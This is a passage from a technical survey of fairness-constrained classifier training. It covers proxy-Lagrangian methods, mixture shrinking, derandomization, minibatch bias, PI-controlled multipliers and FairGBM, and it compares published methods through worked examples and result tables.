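The regrets shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. With four constraints whose violations never exceed 1, guaranteeing an ε_λ of 0.01 with 95 percent probability takes about 39 million rounds. Each round is a single gradient step, which takes far less computation than a round of the reduction, but the published experiments used many fewer steps. The result also requires the loss and the surrogates to be convex in the parameters, which excludes neural networks. A version for other models requires the program to find the best model in every round, but surrogates would be unnecessary if it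 could do that.

### Shrinking the mixture

A mixture of thousands of neural networks is impractical to store, let alone to check. Cotter and colleagues reduce it to at most m + 1 models with a linear program. After training, the program calculates the loss and the counted violations of every saved model. It then looks for probabilities p₁, …, p_T that

minimize Σₜ pₜ lossₜ, subject to Σₜ pₜ gᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ε for every constraint i.

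The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. If no mixture satisfies the constraints with ε = 0, the program searches for the smallest ε that works.

The limit of m + 1 holds because a linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region. With T unknown probabilities, a corner is a point where T independent conditions hold exactly. One is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m come from the constraints. The remaining conditions, at least T − m − 1 of them, each require a different probability to be zero, which leaves at most m + 1 nonzero.

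To see the benefit, suppose training on the running example saved five models and the only limit is A − B ≤ 0.05.

| Saved model | TPR in A | TPR in B | TPR gap | Mistakes | Probability after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 36 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 38 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 41 | 0 |

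An equal mixture of all five models has a gap of 0.05 and makes 44.2 mistakes on average, mainly because of the untrained first model. The linear program finds a mixture of two models with the same gap and 37.3 mistakes. Its solution is never worse on the training data than the original mixture. The solution also lies at the limit of the constraint, which is why shrunk mixtures often have a training violation of exactly zero.

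### Hinge constraints against proxy constraints

Cotter and colleagues tested these ideas on seven datasets, three public and four from Google. They compared three training methods. In the first, both players used hinge surrogates. In the second, only the model player did, and the multiplier player minimized swap regret. The third replaced the second's swap-regret update with the simpler update for external regret. For each method they evaluated four classifiers: the last model, the best single model, an equal mixture of all the saved models, and the shrunk mixture. The equal mixture differs slightly from the theorem's mixture, which weights the models by λ₀.

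Choosing a step size is difficult when both loss and constraint violation matter. Cotter and colleagues ranked the candidate step sizes on validation data, once by loss and once by largest constraint violation, and picked the one with the best result on the worse of its two ranks. They chose the best single model the same way, using the training data.

The COMPAS experiment used a neural network with 10 hidden units, trained on 4,320 people and tested on 1,225. The constraints limited the TPR for Black, white, male and female defendants to at most five percentage points above the overall TPR. A positive is someone who reoffends, so the constraints limit how much more often the classifier correctly identifies reoffenders in one group than overall. They do not restrict the FPR, the subject of ProPublica's complaint. Each violation in the table is the largest amount by which any group exceeds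 the limit.

| Who uses the hinge | Final classifier | Test error | Training violation | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | | 0.311 | 0.115 | 0.108 |
| Both players | Last model | 0.323 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| Both players | Best model | 0.322 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Both players | Equal mixture | 0.320 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| Both players | Shrunk mixture | 0.368 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Model player only (swap) | Last model | 0.316 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
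| Model player only (swap) | Best model | 0.313 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Model player only (swap) | Equal mixture | 0.322 | 0.026 | 0.055 |
| Model player only (swap) | Shrunk mixture | 0.317 | 0.0004 | 0.011 |

When both players used the hinge, the last model violated the constraints on the training data more than a model trained without constraints did. Shrinking the mixture removed its training violation but raised its test error from 0.320 to 0.368. With proxy constraints, the shrunk mixture nearly met the constraints on new people, and its error was less than one percentage point above that of the unconstrained model.

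If Cotter and colleagues used the standard hinge bounds for both rates, no model could have satisfied the hinge constraints. Every defendant is either male or female, so averaging the men's and women's constraints, weighted by their numbers of positives, gives a hinge total of at least 2, above the limit of 1.05. The comparison would still be fair for a developer who would have used the hinge the same way, but it would not show how the hinge performs when its constraints can be satisfied.

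Results are more balanced on a business-matching task at Google, in which a classifier decides whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The classifier had to reach a TPR of 95 percent in each of 16 countries and for both chain and non-chain businesses, and its accuracy on non-chain businesses could be at most ten points lower than on chains. This makes 19 constraints, with only 11,560 training examples.

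| Who uses the hinge | Final classifier | Test error | Training violation | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | | 0.152 | 0.173 | 0.236 |
| Both players | Last model | 0.262 | −0.018 | 0.042 |
| Both players | Best model | 0.279 | −0.008 | 0.003 |
| Both players | Equal mixture | 0.345 | −0.026 | −0.008 |
| Both players | Shrunk mixture | 0.254 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Model player only (swap) | Last model | 0.193 | 0.025 | 0.085 |
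| Model player only (swap) | Best model | 0.170 | 0.068 | 0.171 |
| Model player only (swap) | Equal mixture | 0.176 | 0.095 | 0.193 |
| Model player only (swap) | Shrunk mixture | 0.198 | 0 | 0.090 |

Both shrunk mixtures met the constraints exactly in training. On the test data, the one from proxy constraints made fewer errors (0.198 against 0.254) but violated the constraints more (0.090 against 0.028). If the worst violation was in a country's TPR, that TPR was 86 percent instead of 95. The hinge models were stricter than necessary, which made them less accurate but left a margin for new data. Cotter and colleagues did not test whether proxy constraints with a higher target, say 97 percent, would have given the same margin with less loss of accuracy, but they advise developers to set stricter limits than they need when the groups are small.

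The same trade-off appeared on a much larger dataset, with 1.28 million training examples, where the task was to discard irrelevant search results. The shrunk proxy mixture had a test error of 0.324 and a violation of 0.013, while the hinge had a test error of 0.337 and a violation of −0.001.

Across the seven datasets, proxy constraints solved the training problem better. With the external-regret update, the shrunk mixture had a lower training error than its hinge counterpart on six datasets, without a larger violation. Cotter and colleagues count all seven, but on one the proxy error was 0.0004 higher. On test data, most comparisons were trade-offs between error and violation, and they call the question of which method gives better solutions in practice "inconclusive". Later tests by Lohaus and colleagues, in which this approach roughly matched SearchFair, are stronger evidence that it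 avoids the worst surrogate errors.

### Which model to keep

The last model was the riskiest choice. On four of the seven datasets, it was strictly worse on test data than the best single model. On Bank Marketing, the last hinge model gave everyone the same decision, which satisfies any limit on acceptance gaps. During training on COMPAS, the error and the violations kept oscillating, as they can when no single model is an equilibrium. The quality of the last model therefore depends on when training stops.

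The best single model usually did about as well as the shrunk mixture. On COMPAS, with proxy constraints, it made about six fewer mistakes among the 1,225 test defendants, but its constraint violation was 0.036 instead of 0.011. On the task of deciding whether a search query calls for a map, the linear program put all its weight on the best model, so the shrunk mixture was identical to it. The equal mixture often did poorly, probably because it includes models from early in training.

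The swap-regret update also mattered less than the theory suggests. The external-regret version usually had slightly smaller test violations and slightly more errors. On COMPAS, its best single model had a test error of 0.310 and met every limit on both the training and the test data. The swap version was clearly better only on the map task, where its shrunk mixture had a training error of 0.295 and no violation, against 0.307 and 0.009 for the external-regret version.

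Cotter and colleagues therefore recommend either the shrunk mixture with swap regret or the simpler combination of external regret and the best single model. The second option requires little more than ordinary gradient training. It uses the hinge in the model's gradient, updates the multipliers with counted rates, and saves models during training so that one can be chosen at the end. They advise against using the surrogate for both players, because that approach is hardly simpler and generally performed worse.

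### A third player for nonlinear criteria

The proxy-Lagrangian handles weighted sums of rates. Some goals are nonlinear functions of several rates, and replacing those rates with surrogates can make the function meaningless. For example, the geometric mean of the TPR and the true negative rate is the square root of their product, but a concave surrogate that stays below a rate can be negative, which can leave the square root undefined.

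Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, separate the rates from the nonlinear function by adding a target ξₖ for each rate Rₖ. (They call the targets slack variables, but these have nothing to do with the slack in a fairness limit.) To minimize an increasing function ψ of the rates, the program solves

minimize ψ(ξ₁, …, ξ_K), subject to Rₖ(θ) ≤ ξₖ for every k.

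The Lagrangian splits into two parts,

[ψ(ξ) − Σₖ λₖ ξₖ] + Σₖ λₖ Rₖ(θ).

A third player chooses the targets to minimize the first part, which does not depend on the model and can often be solved exactly. The model player minimizes the second part with surrogates in place of the rates. The multiplier player uses the counted rates, raising λₖ while Rₖ is above its target and lowering it otherwise.

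Suppose a developer wants to minimize the sum of the squares of the two groups' false negative rates, which gives more weight to the group with the higher rate. The best target ξ for each group is half its multiplier, λ/2. In the running example, the false negative rates are 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If the model stayed fixed, each target would settle at the group's counted rate, so the multipliers would be 0.4 for group A and 0.8 for group B, the slopes of the squares at those rates. The model player therefore minimizes an ordinary weighted sum in which group B's rate counts twice as much, and the weights change as the rates do. Only counted rates and targets enter the nonlinear function, so its inputs are always sensible.

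The earlier papers had left open whether the simpler external-regret update converges. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that it does when the loss and surrogates are convex and the cap on the multipliers grows with the number of rounds T. A faster-growing cap tightens the bound on the violations but loosens the bound on the loss. When the two bounds are balanced, both shrink like T^(−1/4), so reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for the swap-regret version. As before, the loss is compared with that of models that satisfy the surrogate constraints.

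They tested the method on six datasets with linear models and 5,000 gradient steps. They aimed to bring each group's acceptance rate close to the overall share of positives while keeping the error at most 1.1 times that of an unconstrained model. They measured the gap between these two proportions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are equal. The table compares their method with a version in which the surrogate also determines the multipliers. Each cell gives the divergence on test data and, in brackets, the error relative to the unconstrained model. All figures are for shrunk mixtures.

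| Dataset | Surrogate in both updates | Surrogate in the model update only |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.009 (1.03) | 0.000 (1.03) |
| Communities | 0.158 (1.11) | 0.094 (1.11) |
| Law school | 0.040 (1.09) | 0.054 (1.12) |
| Adult | 0.071 (1.03) | 0.014 (1.10) |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.083 (1.18) | 0.133 (1.09) |
| Business matching | 0.007 (1.03) | 0.007 (1.07) |

On COMPAS and the communities data, updating the multipliers with counted rates instead of the surrogate reduced the disparity at the same error. On Adult it also reduced the disparity, but the error rose, though it stayed within the limit. On the Wikipedia comments it kept the error within the limit, which the version using the surrogate for both updates exceeded, but it left a larger disparity. On the law school data, error and disparity were both slightly higher with counted rates.

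Equal precision remains difficult because it compares two ratios, and the problem stays non-convex even with targets for the numerators and denominators. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two heuristics without guarantees. They tested them with the constraint that the protected group's F1 score be no more than 0.01 below everyone else's. On COMPAS, the first heuristic cut the violation from 0.14 to 0.04, and overall F1 fell from 0.652 to 0.618.

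### Identical people, different answers

A mixture satisfies its constraints on average by deciding some cases at random. In the running example's shrunk mixture, the two models disagree about 12 of the 200 people, nine in group A and three in group B, so whether those 12 get a loan depends on the random draw. Two of them with identical records may get different decisions, and one of them who applies twice may be refused once and accepted once.

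Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, list several objections to randomized classifiers. They are hard to test and debug, they violate the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes, and they invite repeated attempts. If a spam filter randomly lets through 1 percent of the copies of a message, a spammer can send hundreds of copies. However, people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust the procedure, whatever their own result. That defense is more suitable for allocating scarce places than for judging whether a person will reoffend.

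The developer could avoid the problem by keeping one model. This often works for constraints on weighted sums of rates, but less reliably for constraints on ratios. On the law school data, a mixture from the second heuristic of Narasimhan and colleagues reduced the violation of the F1 constraint from 0.08 to 0.01, while the best single model left it at 0.08.

*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that randomized classifiers can systematically outperform deterministic ones on general performance measures, so the advantage of randomness is not always an artifact of training. This advantage depends on many people sharing the same probability of being positive, and an optimal classifier can randomize only for those exactly at the threshold.

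### Replacing the draw with a fixed rule

A developer who has trained a mixture can try to turn it into a deterministic classifier with nearly the same rates. Write f(x) for the probability that the mixture accepts a person with record x. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta proved a limit on how well this can work. For any group and any deterministic classifier, there is some rate that differs from the mixture's by at least

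(share of the group with record x) × min(f(x), 1 − f(x)),

for whichever record makes this product largest. If a tenth of group A's positives have identical records and the mixture accepts each with probability ½, a deterministic rule must accept all or none of them, and the group's TPR changes by 0.05 either way. When no record is common, the limit is close to zero.

The standard rule accepts everyone with f(x) above ½. For a mixture of two models, this returns the more probable one. In the running example, that model has no TPR gap and so complies with the limit, but if a model that breaks the limit has a probability of 0.6, the rule returns that model instead. Having more people with different records does not solve this problem. If f(x) is 0.51 for everyone, the rule accepts everyone, while the mixture would reject 49 percent.

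Hashing follows the mixture's rates much more closely. A hash function turns each person's record into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for that record. The classifier accepts the person if f(x) is at least that number. A person who applies twice with the same record gets the same answer, and among many people with different records, the accepted share is close to the mixture's. When records are spread evenly, the bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of different records.

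Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta tested the rules on matching the two groups' TPRs at several levels of FPR. On the law school test data, thresholding at ½ changed the mixture's fairness measure by as much as 0.11, compared with 0.03 for hashing. On the communities data, thresholding changed it by 0.03 and hashing by 0.01. On COMPAS, thresholding changed it by 0.00 and hashing by 0.03, so thresholding, the standard rule, is sometimes good enough.

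However, two almost identical applicants can have unrelated hashes, so hashing makes the decision arbitrary instead of random. A spammer could still get through by adding a space to the message. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) formalized this objection in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. They call a classifier fair to individuals if the acceptance probabilities of any two people differ by at most α times the distance between their records, plus a small constant β. They constructed datasets of any size on which the original randomized classifier meets this standard with β = 0, but hashing violates it for every pair of people unless β is almost ½. Tossing a separate coin for each person would give ½, so hashing can be nearly as inconsistent.

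Their simplest alternative draws a single random threshold r and accepts everyone with f(x) at or above it. On average over the draw, this preserves individual fairness exactly. But the group rates now depend on a single random number. In the shrunk mixture of the running example, f(x) is 1/3 for the nine people in group A whom only the less probable model accepts, and 2/3 for the three people in group B whom only the more probable one accepts.

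| Threshold r | TPR in A | TPR in B | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The average gap is 0.05, as the constraint requires, but the lender has a one-in-three chance of ending up with a fixed classifier whose gap is 0.10. In this case the lender can check the gap and choose another threshold, but with many constraints there may be no threshold that meets them all.

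Between these extremes, the developer can group similar people into clusters and give everyone in a cluster the same hash. Larger clusters make the treatment of similar people more consistent but match the mixture's rates less closely. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta also propose dividing each cluster among the mixture's models in proportion to their probabilities. This method needs fewer divisions than hashing for the same accuracy.

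Wu and colleagues use locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give nearby records the same hash. On average over the choice of hash function, it raises α by at most ½ and β by a small amount. With high probability, it also keeps the overall rates close to the mixture's. Both approaches require the developer to decide which applicants count as similar. If the distance measure relies on features that differ between groups, such as postcode, two equally creditworthy applicants from different groups may count as dissimilar, and the guarantee then does little to ensure they receive the same answer.

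## Constrained training of neural networks and boosted trees

In its simpler form, the proxy-constraint method repeats two updates for every batch of data:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ × violation)

θ ← θ − η_θ × gradient of [loss + λ × surrogate violation],

where η_λ and η_θ are step sizes. This procedure is called gradient descent-ascent, because it descends in the model's parameters and ascends in the multipliers. In the running example with a slack of 0.05, the violation is 0.15, so with η_λ = 0.1 the multiplier grows by 0.015 per step until the model responds. Many programs use the surrogate in the first line too, which lets surrogate error back in.

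When η_λ = 0, the multiplier stays at its initial value and the method becomes training with a fixed penalty, which is still the common way to add a fairness goal to a neural network.

### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, in *Position* (2025, since revised), argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default when a requirement must be met. Their simplest example is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at most ε. Since cos x falls as x rises, the solution is the largest permitted value, x = arcsin ε.

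The penalized version minimizes cos x + c sin x, which is concave, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 violates the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. No weight c gives the solution in between, just as no multiplier gave the classifier M2 in the earlier example of a duality gap.

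Plain descent-ascent also fails here, either oscillating around the solution or getting stuck at an end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier to find the solution at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. A developer who accepts randomness can do better by choosing x at random. With ε = 0.6, the best single value of x gives cos x = 0.8, but choosing π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise meets the limit on average and lowers the average of cos x to 0.4.

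Their second test concerns tuning. It uses 400 artificial points from Cotter and colleagues, half in each class, and a linear model whose average predicted probability of class 0 must be at least 70 percent. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to 70 percent, with an accuracy of 84 percent, but none of the penalty weights did. A weight of 1 gave an average of 54 percent, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75 percent but an accuracy of only 74 percent.

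The multiplier settled at 1.83, between those two weights, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty. The test therefore shows that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight, not that penalties cannot work. It also leaves out the main difficulty with rate constraints, because it constrained average probabilities, whereas Cotter and colleagues had constrained the share of actual decisions. The model met its limit, but its decisions put fewer than 70 percent of the points in class 0, since a classifier that is right about 84.25 percent of these points can put at most 65.75 percent of them there.

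Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning and is harder to notice than raising a stated limit on a gap.

They list several counterarguments. A penalty suits a preference that has no clear threshold, keeps the training program simple, and often gives an acceptable result with moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but not on new data. They answer these last two objections by arguing that penalized training is just as noisy and non-convex and need not generalize any better. Neither approach has an advantage on those points, so the case for constraints rests on easier tuning and a stated limit.

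Results from another field are less favorable to plain multipliers. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, trained small networks to fit a curve that must never decrease. Plain descent-ascent and a penalty method each produced a curve with no violations in 2 of 100 runs, but the penalty produced smaller violations in the other runs. Once a constraint is satisfied with some margin, its multiplier falls to zero and no longer keeps the model from violating the constraint again. The penalty applied only to violations and grew during training, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. The task had 200 constraints, one for each point on a grid, so it is only a loose guide to problems with a few group rates.

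### What a minibatch does to a rate

Neural networks usually train on minibatches, which are small random samples of the data. A batch of 32 from the running example contains on average 32 × 50/200 = 8 positives from group A and 32 × 20/200 = 3.2 from group B. If the program draws people independently, 3.4 percent of batches contain no positives from group B, so the group's TPR is undefined in those batches. If group B had 2 positives per 200 people instead of 20, 72 percent of batches would contain none.

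In a batch with three positives from group B, the group's TPR can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Batch TPRs are noisy but correct on average, as long as the program skips batches with no positives from group B. If it records a TPR of zero for those batches instead, the group's average TPR falls from 0.6 to 0.58.

Taking an absolute value creates a much larger bias. Suppose both groups have a TPR of 0.7, so the true gap is zero. In batches with eight positives from group A and three from group B, the absolute gap still averages 0.25, because sampling errors in either direction make it positive. A penalty on the absolute gap therefore mostly penalizes noise. This noise disappears when both TPRs are 0 or 1, so the penalty also pushes training toward classifiers that give everyone the same decision. Two one-sided constraints avoid the problem because each uses the signed gap, which averages zero.

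Ratios are also biased. In the same batches, excluding those where the divisor is zero, group B's TPR divided by group A's averages 1.07, and group A's divided by group B's averages 1.13, so whichever group is in the numerator appears to have the higher rate. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) provides penalties for PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework. One of them is built from |group rate / overall rate − 1|, which combines a ratio with an absolute value.

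*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that its own penalty has such a bias and corrects it by drawing batches of random size. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) instead designs a penalty, FERMI, for which training provably converges even with small batches. On the Adult data under demographic parity, FERMI did almost as well with batches of 4 as with the full dataset. With batches of 1, the competing methods could not beat a naive baseline. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), a later variant, also maintained its performance at batch sizes of 2 and 8, where every competitor except the original FERMI did worse.

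Larger batches are the simplest remedy when memory allows. A batch of 1,024 from a population like the one in the running example would contain about 102 positives from group B, and the estimate of that group's TPR would typically be off by 0.05.

Stratified sampling fixes the number of people from each group in a batch. A batch of 32 could hold eight people from each combination of group and label, so no group would ever be missing. Group B's positives would then make up a quarter of the batch instead of a tenth, and the program would have to multiply their training loss by 0.4 to compensate. *FairBatch* (2020) instead adjusts the groups' shares of the batches during training to make the model fairer, so the sampling serves the same purpose as a multiplier.

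A third remedy is to keep a running average of the violation over many batches. If each new batch gets a weight of 0.01, the average is about 14 times less noisy than an estimate from a single batch, though it partly reflects older versions of the model.

### Damping the multipliers

Multipliers can fluctuate even without noise. A multiplier adds up all past violations, so it is large after a long period of violation. It starts to fall only after it has pushed the model further than the constraint requires, and it may then fall so low that the model violates the constraint again.

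Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, borrow a remedy from control engineering. A proportional-integral (PI) controller responds to the current error as well as to the accumulated error. In each step, it changes the multiplier by

κᵢ × violation + κₚ × (change in the violation).

With κₚ = 0, this is the ordinary update. Suppose κᵢ = 1, κₚ = 4 and the violation has just fallen from 0.15 to 0.10. The ordinary update would add 0.10 to the multiplier. The controller changes it by 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so the multiplier starts to fall before the model reaches the limit. If the violation had risen from 0.10 to 0.15, the controller would have added 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35.

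Momentum, the usual way to speed up gradient descent, makes the problem worse. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that it amounts to a controller with a negative κₚ, which pushes hardest when the violation is already shrinking.

In their fairness test, a neural network trained on the Adult data had to satisfy demographic parity across ten combinations of race and gender. They updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data, using the whole training set, which removes batch noise from the violations. Without constraints, the largest violation was 20 percentage points. The ordinary update and the controller both reduced it to about 1.7 points, but the controller did so faster and with higher training accuracy (92.4 percent versus 89 percent). The controller needed a running average of the violations, because without one it amplified the remaining noise and became unstable.

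An augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect. It adds (ρ/2) × violation² to the Lagrangian, so the pressure on the model depends on the current violation as well as on the multiplier. In the cosine example, the ordinary Lagrangian is concave, and at the correct multiplier the solution is its maximum, so gradient descent moves away from it. The squared term turns that point into a local minimum if ρ is large enough, which for ε = 0.6 means above about 2. In the curve-fitting test of Wiedemann and colleagues, the augmented Lagrangian had no violations in 73 of 100 runs.

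However, the square of a noisy estimate is biased in the same way as its absolute value. With equal TPRs of 0.7 and the small batches described above, the squared gap averages 0.096, the value a true gap of 0.31 would give. A program can avoid this by estimating the violation on one batch and its gradient on another, because the errors are then independent.

### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues use this two-batch estimate in one of the methods they compare on American census data. In the main task, a network with two hidden layers predicts whether a person in Oklahoma earns more than $50,000, using records of 17,917 people. The groups are white and non-white people, and race is not an input to the model.

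Two of the methods use an augmented Lagrangian, and the smoothed version also pulls the parameters toward a running average of their earlier values. The switching method, which has no multipliers, takes a step to reduce the loss when the estimated violation is within a tolerance and a step to reduce the violation otherwise. The "ghost" method solves a small optimization problem for each step. It computes the step on a batch of random size and on each half of that batch, and uses the difference to correct for the bias of small batches.

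All four limit the difference between the groups' average losses rather than their rates computed by counting. Kliachkin and colleagues chose this because the loss is continuous. The table shows average test results over ten runs. The rate disparity is the average distance of the groups' TPRs and FPRs from each rate's mean across the two groups, which is half the average gap between the groups' rates.

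| Method | Rate disparity | Acceptance disparity | Share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.155 | 0.098 | 0.209 |
| Penalty from the FAIRRET library | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.211 |
| Ghost | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.239 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.114 | 0.058 | 0.244 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.223 |
| Switching | 0.168 | 0.103 | 0.212 |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian offered the best compromise, cutting the rate disparity by 30 percent while lowering accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Kliachkin and colleagues say that both augmented Lagrangian methods also improved equality of predictive values, but with the unsmoothed method, the disparity in predictive values rose from 0.061 to 0.221 on test data.

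Kliachkin and colleagues report that the switching method satisfied the loss constraint best, yet its rate disparity was slightly larger than without any constraint. They suggest that its settings favored the training loss over the constraint, but this is hard to reconcile with how well it satisfied the constraint. A more likely explanation is that groups with equal losses can still have different error rates. In the running example, group B has fewer mistakes overall but twice the false negative rate, so a limit on the groups' overall losses would probably favor group A. The benchmark also describes a version restricted to positives, which would match equal opportunity more closely, but does not test it.

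A second task, in Virginia, had five groups defined by marital status. A penalty with a well-chosen weight performed about as well as the three constrained methods tested there, although it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on test data. Its results depended heavily on the weight, which supports Ramirez and colleagues' argument about tuning. Kliachkin and colleagues point out that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for problems as general as these.

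### Boosted trees

Descent-ascent also works for boosted decision trees, which lenders and banks often prefer for tabular data. Each round of boosting calculates how the loss would change if each person's score moved slightly (the gradient), and adds a small tree fitted to the direction of improvement. A constraint can therefore be added by changing the gradient for each score, with no other change to the training.

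*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) does this with proxy constraints. For equal opportunity, it uses the average logistic loss over a group's positives as a surrogate for the group's false negative rate. In the running example, the constraint's gradient would raise the scores of group B's positives and lower those of group A's, so the method partly levels down unless the training loss prevents it.

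A randomized classifier trained by boosting also needs little storage. The model after round 50 consists of the first 50 trees of the final model, so the program can draw a round at random and use only the trees up to that round.

Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on 1.6 million census records. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with equal false negative rates for men and women. They trained 100 models with each method and chose among them by a weighted average of accuracy (weight 0.75) and fairness (weight 0.25). A fairness score of 100 means the two groups' false negative rates are equal.

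| Method | Fairness | Accuracy (percent) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, no constraint | 74.6 | 81.1 | 4.6 |
| FairGBM | 99.3 | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient | 93.8 | 81.6 | 99.4 |

FairGBM was fairer than Fairlearn's reduction at the same accuracy and took a tenth of the time. The comparison somewhat understates the reduction's performance, because it had only 10 rounds per run instead of the default maximum of 50. The reduction was unusable on a second task, detecting fraudulent applications for bank accounts, because it returns only yes-or-no decisions. The bank needed a score with a threshold it could set to block at most 5 percent of legitimate customers. Cruz and colleagues constrained the FPR gap between age groups on this task, and FairGBM caught 65.9 percent of the fraud, compared with 61.1 percent for the unconstrained model, and was fairer.

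### Software libraries and private training

TFCO, Google's library for the methods of Cotter and colleagues, works with neural networks written in TensorFlow. In *Cooper*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) report that nobody actively maintains TFCO anymore. Their library, Cooper, brings the same approach to PyTorch. The developer writes a function that returns the loss and the constraint violations, and Cooper updates the model and the multipliers. It supports proxy constraints, augmented Lagrangians and PI controllers. In two tests that Ramirez and colleagues ran with Cooper, constrained training took about 5 and 2 percent longer than training with a fixed penalty.

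Differential privacy makes rate constraints harder to enforce. Private training normally clips each person's gradient to a maximum size and adds random noise to the sum. This works because each person's part of the training loss depends only on that person. A group's rate also depends on how many of its members are in the batch, so adding one person changes the gradient for everyone else.

Yaghini and colleagues solve this with a small table of counts for each batch. For every group and class, the program adds up the predicted probabilities and adds noise. One person can change the table by at most 1 in total, so moderate noise is enough to hide that person's contribution. The model update and the multiplier update both use this noisy table, so the privacy loss is incurred only once. The noise is a serious problem in small batches. With a privacy parameter of 1 for a single step, its typical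 size is 1.4, almost half of the 3.2 positives that group B contributes to a batch of 32.

On Adult, the private models met the requested limits in their actual decisions, although both updates used predicted probabilities. On the CelebA photographs, a network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90 percent accuracy with an acceptance gap of 10 percentage points, compared with 95 percent for a model without privacy. Clipping can also prevent a model from meeting a constraint. When Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero on Adult, the model could not reach it with a maximum gradient size below 12.5, even without added noise. This is probably because clipping caps the constraint's part of the gradient, so increasing the multiplier eventually has no further effect.

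### Layers that adjust a batch of outputs

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) builds the constraint into the network's final layer, which replaces the outputs for a whole batch with the closest set of outputs whose group averages differ by at most ε. For two groups and one limit, the layer shifts each group's outputs by a constant, with the larger shift for the smaller group. It has a gradient almost everywhere, so the rest of the network can learn to produce outputs that need little correction.

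The guarantee applies to average outputs, not decisions, so it has the same weakness as the linear surrogate. In the earlier example with eight positives, the layer would leave the scores and their TPR gap unchanged.

A model can also give groups equal average outputs in every batch but unequal averages overall, because the mix of groups varies between batches. Troxell and colleagues prove a bound that allows an additional gap of 0.4 if the average outputs stay between −1 and 1, each group makes up half of the data, and a group's share of a batch can be off by 10 percentage points. Stratifying the batches by group removes this term from the bound. For small batches after deployment, Troxell and colleagues replace the strict limit with a multiplier that rises whenever a batch's gap exceeds ε, which keeps the average gap per batch within the limit in the long run.

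Troxell and colleagues tested the layer on detecting smiles in CelebA, with limits on the gaps in average output between race and gender groups. A standard image network trained with the layer reached 90.4 percent accuracy, compared with 88.5 percent when they trained the network normally and applied the same correction afterward. Networks trained with a penalty reached 50 percent, because meeting a tolerance of 0.001 required a penalty weight so large that it overwhelmed the training loss. They did not test adaptive multipliers in training, which would have been a stronger baseline.

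The layer needs each person's group at the time of the decision, and a person's output can depend on who else is in the batch. For equalized odds, the layer would also have to average the outputs of positives and negatives separately. A lender can do that for past borrowers, but it does not know which new applicants will repay.

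## Do constraints met in training hold on new data?

A lender trains on past borrowers but wants equal rates among future applicants. The training program can count a group's TPR exactly, but only for the people in the training data, and another sample from the same population would give a somewhat different rate. For a fixed model, the typical distance between the TPR in a sample and the TPR in the population is the standard error,

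√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the TPR in the population and n is the number of positives in the sample. For the FPR, n is the number of negatives.

In the running example, the standard error of the TPR is about 0.057 for group A, which has 50 positives, and 0.110 for group B, which has 20. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.123. A 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of 0.2 runs from −0.04 to 0.44, so these data do not rule out equal TPRs.

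Training adds another error because the program picks a model partly for how equal the groups' rates look in the training data. The gap between groups in that data therefore tends to understate the gap in new data.

### A constraint that failed on Adult

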